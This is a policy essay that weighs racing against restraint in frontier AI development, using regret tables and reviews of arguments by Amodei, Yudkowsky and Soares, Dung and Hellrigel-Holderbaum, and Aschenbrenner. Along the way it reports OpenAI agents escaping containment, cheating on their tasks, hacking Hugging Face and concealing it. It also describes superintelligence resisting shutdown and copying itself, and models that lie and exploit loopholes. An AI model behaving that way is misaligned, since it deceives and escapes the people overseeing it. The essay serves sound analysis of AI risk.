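# Racing or holding back on AI: which mistake would cost more

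## The two mistakes and how to compare them

How fast to build advanced AI became an open political dispute in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three leading American developers, called for a slowdown (Martin, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). US officials answered that China would pull ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its edge under a moratorium (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). By November the US and Chinese governments were planning a dialogue on the most advanced AI while still competing over it (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

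A government or company choosing between racing and restraint can make two mistakes. Racing means developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival or overtake it. Restraint means stopping or holding back that development until people judge it safe, whether one country does so alone or several agree to. Racing is a mistake if nobody can control AI built at that speed. Restraint is a mistake if a country could have built AI safely and, by holding back, lets a rival gain a lasting advantage. Pacing is a middle option in which development of frontier AI continues, but deliberately below the maximum speed.

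Both definitions depend on the facts, whether or not anyone knew them at the time. A government could race on good evidence that AI was controllable and still have wrongly raced, much as a doctor can prescribe a drug that the evidence supports and harm a patient with an allergy nobody knew about.

### Control, speed and dominance

Whether racing is a mistake depends mostly on alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why alignment is hard. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding certain behavior, but the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Good behavior in training is also weak evidence of a system's goals, since many different goals would produce the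 same behavior, so the system may act quite differently once it is in use. Testing is of limited help because frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them.

In the summer of 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and concealed what they were doing. The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. The extreme form of such a failure is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop or correct them.

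That outcome is easiest to imagine with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. They think it is a fallacy that someone could simply switch it off, because that would defeat almost any aim it had. It would therefore have a strong incentive to spread copies of itself or talk people out of switching it off.

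Superintelligence might also arrive quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. It is less clear how far the process would transform economies and armies, since even brilliant inventions have to be procured and produced before they change anything.

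The other side fears what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the reasoning behind this fear in *Against racing to AGI*, though they doubt its conclusion. In this argument, a country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, could automate most or all labor. Its economy and technology would then surge ahead, and that lead would give it military superiority.

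Recursive self-improvement is a reason for both fears. It could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival can close, and it could advance AI beyond its builders' ability to control it.

### Regret, and the four cases

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, regret is a quantity and not a feeling. It is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances:

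*regret = best payoff available in those circumstances − payoff of the choice made*

The best available choice therefore has a regret of zero, even if the outcome is bad. Suppose a farmer can plant one of two fields, and a flood then covers both. The farmer loses the crop but would have lost it in the other field too, so the choice of field has no regret. Likewise, if racing causes a loss of control over AI that restraint would have prevented, the whole loss counts as regret for racing, but a disaster that would have happened under either choice adds no regret to either.

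The payoffs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and other numbers would be defensible. They rate outcomes from the standpoint of one country choosing between racing and holding back. The scale runs from 0, for a permanent loss of control, to 100, for safe AI that arrives early and leaves no rival able to dominate.

*Illustrative payoffs: racing, then restraint*

| | Rival would not exploit restraint | Rival would exploit restraint |
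|---|---|---|
| **AI controllable at racing speed** | 100, 90 | 100, 30 |
| **AI not controllable at racing speed** | 0, 90 | 0, 0 |

Restraint scores 90 rather than 100 when it goes well because people fall ill and die while they wait for medicines that AI would have helped to find. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. The 30 is for a world where AI remains under human control, but the rival controls it and uses its lead to dominate.

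Some of these numbers are too favorable to racing. The payoff of 100 assumes that the country that races also wins, but Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one party can win and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They also argue that a race makes war more likely, and the 100 doesn't include that danger. The 90 in the lower row is also generous to restraint, since it assumes that people use the time to make AI safe and don't just delay the same failure.

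Subtracting each payoff from the better one in its cell gives the regrets.

*Illustrative regrets: racing, then restraint*

| | Rival would not exploit restraint | Rival would exploit restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **AI controllable at racing speed** | 0, 10 | 0, 70 |
| **AI not controllable at racing speed** | 90, 0 | 0, 0 |

The 90 is the loss from racing when AI is uncontrollable at that speed and the rival would have held off (90 − 0). The 70 is the loss from restraint when AI is controllable and the rival takes the lead (100 − 30). The 10 is the loss from delay alone, since the country gets safe AI later than it could have but nobody dominates the country.

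The cell with no regret on either side describes a world where AI built at racing speed escapes control and a rival races even if one country holds back. A loss of control on that scale would cross borders, so the country that holds back fares no better than if it had built the system itself. A country that races in this world still wrongly races, by the definition given earlier, but it ends up no worse off than if it had held back.

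A change in the rival's conduct would help. If both countries held back, they would be in the neighboring cell, where restraint earns 90, and this is much of the case for an international agreement. Amodei makes coordination with authoritarian governments one of the three steps in his plan, but concedes that it may be much harder to achieve than the others.

Setting both values to exactly zero is a simplification, since either choice could turn out better than the other. If one country held back, its rival would face less pressure and have fewer discoveries to copy, which might delay the disaster by a year or two. Alternatively, a country that stayed ahead might build defenses against its rival's runaway AI. But it could do this only while its own AI stayed under control, which in this cell means building below racing speed, so this possibility supports pacing rather than racing.

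### The premises behind the numbers

The cost of each mistake depends on how hard alignment is, whether a lead lasts, what the rival does and how bad the rival's victory would be. People who disagree about racing usually disagree about at least one of these premises, and it helps to know which.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the usual case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is already racing or is likely to. The last three explain why restraint falls as low as 30 when a rival exploits it. The assumptions concern what follows once a country controls AGI, and none establishes that people could control AGI built in a hurry, so the whole argument belongs in the upper row of the table.

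The difficulty of alignment determines which row the world is in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt a simple model by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that makes "controllable at racing speed" more exact. The model compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely at a given moment with the level it has actually reached. Safety research raises the first, and ordinary AI research raises the second. Development is safe as long as the second stays below the first, so the same technology can be controllable at one speed and uncontrollable at another. Amodei (2026) makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing to hold one back, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster.

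If no speed were slow enough to be safe, restraint would have to last forever. Its value would then fall from 90 to that of a world without superintelligence. If that value is 60, racing still carries a regret of 60 where the rival would also hold off.

Nobody can say with much confidence which row describes our situation. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023 and concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

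The 30 assigned to wrongly restraining depends partly on whether the rival's lead lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare AI progress to a staircase of capability levels. A country on step 30 might dominate one on step 15 but perhaps not one on step 29, and followers can stay close by stealing models or training their own on a leader's outputs. If the rival's lead would soon disappear, wrongly restraining leads to something like a bad decade. Raising the 30 to 75 to reflect this reduces the regret from 70 to 25. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a formal model of a leading state and a lagging one: the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a loss of control has to be before a mutual pause becomes stable.

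The table's columns describe what the rival *would* do if the other side held back. The rival's present behavior is only indirect evidence of that, and the evidence is mixed. Forlini reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that China's leader, Xi Jinping, rejected the idea of a slowdown in September 2026, though an analyst she interviewed said he wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. A month later, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

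Many advocates of racing think a country should race whatever its rival does. They see a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of this view, a country scores 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing therefore scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). In the four-case table, the same is true in the upper row, where AI is controllable, but racing is never the better choice in the lower row, where it isn't. The prisoner's dilemma is thus an argument about what to do if AI is controllable, and it can't show that racing is right when controllability is in doubt.

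Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores don't quite remove the dilemma. To account for the dangers of a race, they lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, which is still higher than the 0 a country gets for holding back while the other races. They add in a note that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, which would call for a larger correction. Much of their case depends instead on the claim that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

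Let *x* be the value of the rival's victory. Wrongly restraining then carries a regret of 100 − *x*, and wrongly racing carries a regret of 90. With the other payoffs unchanged, wrongly restraining is the worse mistake only if *x* is below 10, meaning that life under the rival's dominance would be nearly as bad as a permanent loss of control. Some people believe this because they expect a totalitarian order that nobody could ever overthrow. Others think any future in which humans remain alive and in charge of their machines is far better than one in which they are not. The size of a regret doesn't settle the choice, because it leaves out how likely each case is. Decision rules also use the numbers differently. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, while maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

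### Why short timelines do not settle the choice

People on both sides appeal to short timelines, the expectation that AI far beyond today's will arrive within a few years. This expectation is common. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have quickly moved earlier since. Those who favor racing conclude that there is no time to lose, while those who favor restraint conclude that there isn't enough time to get alignment right.

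Both inferences are sound as far as they go, but they cancel out. Suppose superintelligence were thirty years off. A year of either mistake would do little harm, because the country would have decades to catch up after mistaken restraint, and people would have decades to notice the danger and change course after mistaken racing. Say the regrets were 7 for restraint and 9 for racing. If superintelligence were close instead, a year's head start might be permanent and a year's carelessness might be fatal, so the regrets might rise to 70 and 90. Each mistake would be ten times as bad as before, but the comparison between them wouldn't change.

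In practice, a change in timeline may not scale the harm from both mistakes equally, and it also changes the odds. A shorter timeline leaves less time for safety research, which makes the lower row of the table more likely. It also gives a straggler less time to recover, which makes a lead more likely to last. The first effect favors holding back and the second favors racing, so the timeline alone is not a reason to think that either outweighs the other.

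Confidence that superintelligence is possible at all is a slightly different matter, because it may itself encourage racing. It does so in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions under which a pause is rational, since neither state can be sure there is anything to win. But even in that model, confident states turn to racing when they expect a catastrophe to do little enough harm. A forecast of superintelligence in 2028 will give a government a reason to hurry if it trusts its engineers to keep control, and a reason to stop if it doesn't.

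## The case that racing is the worse mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think no government should trust its engineers to keep control of a superintelligence, because nobody knows how. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares is its president, and the two have studied the problem for two decades. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the thesis of their 2025 book is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. If that is right, a country that wins the race would face the same threat as the countries that lose it.

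### Why nobody would win

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay whose co-authors include Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AI progress won't stop at human ability, because computers that learn a task usually go on to do it far better than people. Within a year, for example, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. The essay also argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals of some kind, since companies are competing to build systems that can work toward long-term aims with little supervision.

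Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. Engineers don't write an AI system's behavior line by line, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI's governance team. An automated process sets billions or trillions of numbers inside the system, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers also hadn't solved much easier problems by 2025. Their models still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks, despite efforts to stop them.

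A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to keep them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only once AI is too powerful for anyone to recover from a mistake.

None of these steps depends on who builds the system. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares call AI development a "race to suicide" in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance says that even if the United States beat every other country to superintelligence, the AI systems would sooner or later end up with the power. On this view, the world is in the lower row of the four-case table, where the payoff of 100 for winning doesn't exist.

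*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, also on the book's website, argues that a joint international project would do no better, because working together doesn't help when nobody knows how to make AI safe.

The last step in the argument is that people who wrongly hold back can still build superintelligence later, whereas nobody would survive wrongly racing. Whether governments would lift a ban is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a permanent ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they write that somebody would eventually find a way around one, and that humanity's descendants should be free to explore the stars. They would use the time a ban provides to make people smarter through biotechnology, until researchers could get superintelligence right on the first try. That plan is speculative, and if it failed, a ban on their terms might only postpone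 the disaster.

### Near-certain doom and a one-in-ten chance

If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, racing is the worse mistake on nearly any values. Even someone who fears Chinese dominance more than anything except extinction would have no reason to race, because winning wouldn't prevent extinction. But the argument is only as strong as the claim that extinction is nearly certain, and Lawfare's review of the book concludes that its central thesis is unproven. That thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last could matter a great deal, because weaker systems might help with safety research or fail in ways that frighten governments into acting.

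Soares's forecast is less extreme than the book's title. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. The two are consistent, because the title describes what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, while the forecast has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds it within that time. One *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong weakens the thesis to "everyone (probably) dies" and still concludes that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would be highly unwise.

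Many people who oppose racing are much less confident than that. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they argue that even this is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because holding back on AI could let a rival build it first, a risk regulators don't face when they refuse to license a reactor.

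Finite losses are more useful than unlimited ones for comparing the two mistakes. Even a modest probability of an unlimited loss gives an unlimited expected loss, and somebody who fears a permanent world dictatorship can call that loss unlimited too, which leaves no way to rank the mistakes by expected loss. We can instead weight each of the illustrative regrets from the four-case table by its probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is uncontrollable at racing speed.

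*Expected regret at a 10% chance that AI is uncontrollable*

| | Racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival certain to hold off** | 0.1 × 90 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| **Even odds that the rival exploits restraint** | 0.1 × 0.5 × 90 = 4.5 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 70) = 36 |

Racing and holding back have the same expected regret if the rival is certain to hold off, but racing has much lower expected regret if the rival is less reliable. A 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore not enough by itself to show that racing is the worse choice.

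The result would change if extinction were far worse than its value in the table. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born might raise the 90 to 900. Racing's expected regret at even odds would then be 45, against 36 for restraint. But a dictatorship that lasted just as long would make the lives of those same future people much worse, so the 70 would have to rise as well, unless their lives would still be well worth living.

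Another is that something holds the rival back. Restraint then has the lower expected regret whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. This threshold depends on the halt being fairly short. If the halt never ended, and a world without superintelligence were worth 60 (the value used earlier), the regrets would be 60 for racing and 40 for restraint, and restraint would have the lower expected regret only if the chance of catastrophe were above 40%.

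The moderate argument also holds only if the halt reduces the danger. If people resumed after twenty years and faced the same 10% risk, they would have gained only the twenty years.

Some estimates are well above these thresholds. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10% risk within 20 years is a reasonable figure to give governments, and on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

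### A bad bet even for the likely winner

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing without assuming that doom is likely. For most of their argument, they grant the racers' four assumptions, including that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. They also judge racing by national self-interest alone. They still think racing would be a mistake for the country most likely to win, because a race raises the chance of several different catastrophes. They count an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad.

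Misaligned AGI might seize power. Somebody might use an obedient AGI to take over the world. A country about to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. Rapid AI advances might disrupt one part of society after another until the damage could not be undone. Finally, competition might push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until humans no longer controlled the overall outcome, even though each system did what its user wanted.

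These risks rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the others. If each had a 5% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving alignment would remove only the first risk, lowering that chance to about 19%. It might even make the second more likely, since an AI that reliably follows orders would also follow a tyrant's orders. A country that built AGI without incident would still not be safe, because the same dangers could return with later, more powerful systems.

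A race could also upset nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI could help a country locate its enemy's missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could disable command systems. Faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to call each other on the hotline. *Please don't win the AI race* argues that the United States would blunder by pushing to win, even if American superintelligence stayed under control and in the right hands. It asks readers to imagine China ahead by an unknown margin and refusing to discuss AI governance. An American president would then surely hear proposals for sabotage or worse.

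On alignment, advocates of racing reasonably reply that slowing AI down also slows safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and those systems can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many of the precautions are political, such as legislation and an agreement to keep the loser of a race from starting a war. These take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public oversight harder.

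Their other answer is about safety research, much of which consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. Learning that a system is dangerous does little good if competition makes it impossible to stop. Racing also leaves less time for this research at each stage. If it doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI has half as long to help before its successor replaces it. A racing government could in principle make up for this by putting more people and computers on safety, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw them away from it.

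They also doubt that the winner would gain the advantage it raced for. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at about level two or three on a five-level scale, too low to keep a determined state from stealing their models. A desperate rival could also bomb the data centers. Recursive self-improvement might produce a lead too large for a rival to close by theft, but no country would have the advantage if the AI escaped control in the process.

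These doubts change the payoffs in their version of the prisoner's dilemma. The score for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. The score for mutual restraint then rises to 5 because cooperation would make AI safer. Only the order of the numbers matters. In the final version, a country does best to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races.

That last result is a problem for them that they don't fully resolve. They concede that most of the five risks are present even if only the rival races, and the second, a takeover with obedient AI, is what advocates of racing fear from China. The list of catastrophes therefore counts against racing only if one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, but take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they consider such certainty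 unrealistic. They are more persuasive against people who think solving alignment would make the race safe.

### A halt for everyone

If the case depends on the rival also stopping, the natural proposal is to stop everyone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right.

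The first condition would require developers to convince scientists that superintelligence is safe, rather than requiring opponents to show that it is dangerous. The second would keep the ban in place even for a system that every scientist considered controllable, if the public didn't want it. But the sentence doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, and experts disagree so widely about AI that they might never reach a consensus. The ban could then become permanent in practice, like the one in a bill that *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes.

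Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to work out how a halt could operate. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries, and each could check on the other. The main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Developers could keep training existing models, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.

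Under these limits, nobody could legally train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 without a special exemption. The Chinese company used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, which it released in early 2025. People could keep using existing models. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that most people would notice only that ChatGPT didn't change as often.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP and about two years to complete one of 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for breaking the main limit.

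Better algorithms would gradually make both rules ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could match the results of a 10²⁴ run with a run small enough to need no approval. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Approved medium-sized runs could use only techniques on an official list. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Under Article IX of an earlier draft on the book's website, they would also punish people who did forbidden research.

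Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse its surveillance powers, but they expect an unregulated race to concentrate power even more. They want an agreement that could last for decades, because a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. The agreement could fail sooner if leaders suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence, since they might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

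The draft may also be out of date. It concentrates on training, but Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more invasive. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement since the summer of 2026, AI may already have reached that point.

In 2025 they also conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. It had grown a year later, when senior politicians were debating a ban and, as Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement*, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race. But even those leaders were calling for pacing and coordination, which fall well short of a halt. MIRI's fallback is for governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development, and decide later whether to use it. Some campaigners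 expect a frightening accident to create the political will that is still missing, but Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* against waiting for another one.

### If a rival carries on

One objection to restraint is that a country that stops alone gives up its lead and leaves the danger in place. The people who want a halt mostly agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The campaign group PauseAI writes in *Building the Pause Button* that it doesn't expect any single country to pause. Supporters of a halt propose a global one with inspections and penalties. The objection doesn't refute that proposal, but it does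 mean that their argument gives a country no strong reason to stop while others refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares think countries would keep to such a halt if their leaders understood the threat. They argue that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but hasn't used them, because its leaders don't want to die, and that no country would cheat on a treaty if it believed cheating was suicidal. They concede that some government might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they reject those odds.

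This reply works only if leaders accept the strong version of the argument. The 10% that many experts give is much closer to 5% than to certainty, and a government that believed that estimate might well be tempted to cheat. The halt would then depend on enforcement, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept could mean military force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Using force against China or the United States would risk the kind of war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count among the dangers of racing.

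## The case that holding back is the worse mistake

Advocates of racing expect that if the United States stopped building frontier AI, China would carry on. They argue that a country that lost its lead might never regain it, because AI can speed up the building of better AI. China, an authoritarian state, could then use AI to make its dominance permanent. The risk of humans losing control of AI would also remain, since China would still be building it and the United States would no longer have much say in how.

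If this argument is right, we are in the right-hand column of the four-case table, where the rival exploits restraint and racing carries no regret. Someone who is sure that China would exploit restraint can therefore favor racing without knowing how hard alignment is. Someone less sure might still favor it. If there is a 50% chance that AI is uncontrollable at racing speed, racing has the lower expected regret once the chance that China would exploit restraint is above about 53%.

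### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

The modern version of the argument comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and argued that hundreds of millions of copies of it could then automate AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year or less.

That speed makes a small lead matter. If two countries' AI improves along the same path, with one a year behind the other, and capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the follower's. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to three months for both, capability doubles four times in a year, and the leader's systems are sixteen times as capable. The follower will still reach any given level only a year later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that year to do something the follower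 can't undo.

In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with technology two or three decades ahead of Iraq's won quickly and with few losses. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, perhaps even enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could use them. He also fears that nobody could remove a dictator who had superintelligence. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, but robots would obey, and AI surveillance could find dissidents before they organized.

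He accepts that losing control of AI is a danger, and he considers a close race the most dangerous situation. He expects AI to improve so fast during this period that a country would need extra time in the middle of it to get alignment right, and a large lead would provide that time. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and still finish first, but with a two-month lead it would have to choose between safety and winning.

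This is a good argument for having a lead, but a weaker one for racing. A lead improves safety only if the leader at some point uses it to slow down, and a government that sees every slowdown as helping China never will. Racing may not produce a lead either. If the rival speeds up in response or copies the leader's models, both countries reach advanced AI sooner and the gap stays the same. Aschenbrenner himself puts great weight on stopping theft from the labs, which would protect a lead without building faster. Others who worry about China would use some of the lead to slow down now. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that this is possible if Washington makes a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint as well.

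Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject, since he founded an investment firm focused on AGI around the time he published the essay.

### Washington's answer to the slowdown

In July 2025, the Trump administration's America's AI Action Plan made it official policy to win the race for global dominance in AI. The plan says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It would cut regulation, speed up permits for data centers, sell complete packages of American AI to allies and strengthen export controls on advanced chips. It also acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, so it calls for research on interpreting and controlling them and for tests of whether they threaten national security.

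*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes a broader and more commercial view of a lead than Aschenbrenner does. For Leavy, a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model, one that anybody can download and modify, that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's proposal threatens both ways of winning. It would require inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Leavy says China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads in six months for the Chinese model Qwen.

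A software company that builds on Qwen can switch to an American model later, at some expense, but a country under the military dominance of a superintelligent rival may never be able to escape it. China's success with open models is a reason to worry about American influence and profits, but it doesn't show that restraint would cause a regret close to 70.

When the heads of the leading American developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that he wanted to keep the country's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and that he thought winning would itself help to address the risks. He also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy'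 against AI* (Ayobami, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was more measured, wanted AI labs held accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

House Speaker Johnson rejected both a moratorium and a transnational regulator. In a television interview covered in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026), he warned that government regulation could smother American innovation. But he also told reporters that AI companies should slow down if they wanted to, as Reuters reported, and that AI needed independent auditors and more transparency. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, similarly told the companies that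 the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the warning about China. If Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much ground as it would under a law that slowed them by the same amount. A possible defense is that companies could speed up again as soon as China came close, while Congress might take months to repeal a law. But that defense would make Johnson's position an argument for a flexible slowdown, and would largely remove the national security case against slowing at all.

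Falling behind in AI could be worse than falling behind in most weapons. A country that makes too few missiles can catch up by opening more factories, but AI systems help design their successors, which could make a rival's lead harder to close. Building AI faster also creates a risk that it will escape human control, which building missiles faster doesn't, so the comparison is also a reason to be more careful with AI. Companies that sell military AI have a commercial interest in this debate, since they stand to gain if the government treats the technology as urgent.

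### Doubting the danger and accepting it

Some advocates of racing don't believe that anyone will lose control of AI. Trump told reporters that critics were raising "things that won't happen". Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies regard the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Doescher (2026) goes further in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* and thinks the danger lies in AI that is too weak. People who hold this view place the world in the upper row of the four-case table, and they would see no reason to delay even if China stopped tomorrow.

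Many people in China also suspect that the companies are acting out of self-interest. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps going. That may be right about the companies, but it isn't evidence about alignment, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

Other advocates, including Aschenbrenner and Laffin (2026), accept the danger and would race anyway. Laffin's argument, in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, is much bleaker than Aschenbrenner's. Laffin thinks regulating AI requires a shared morality that America no longer has, so the realistic path is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small".

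This argument depends on the catastrophe being small enough that people can work out what went wrong and change course. Yudkowsky and Soares expect one that nobody survives, and praying for a small one doesn't answer them. Laffin's pessimism about America also weakens the case for an American victory, because a country too divided to agree on rules for AI would presumably be just as divided over what to do with superintelligence.

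Different evidence would change these people's minds. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 should trouble anyone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy. They should trouble Laffin less, because Laffin already expects accidents. A believable Chinese commitment to slow down would matter far more to people who, like Laffin, accept the danger.

### A simulation in which racing narrowly wins

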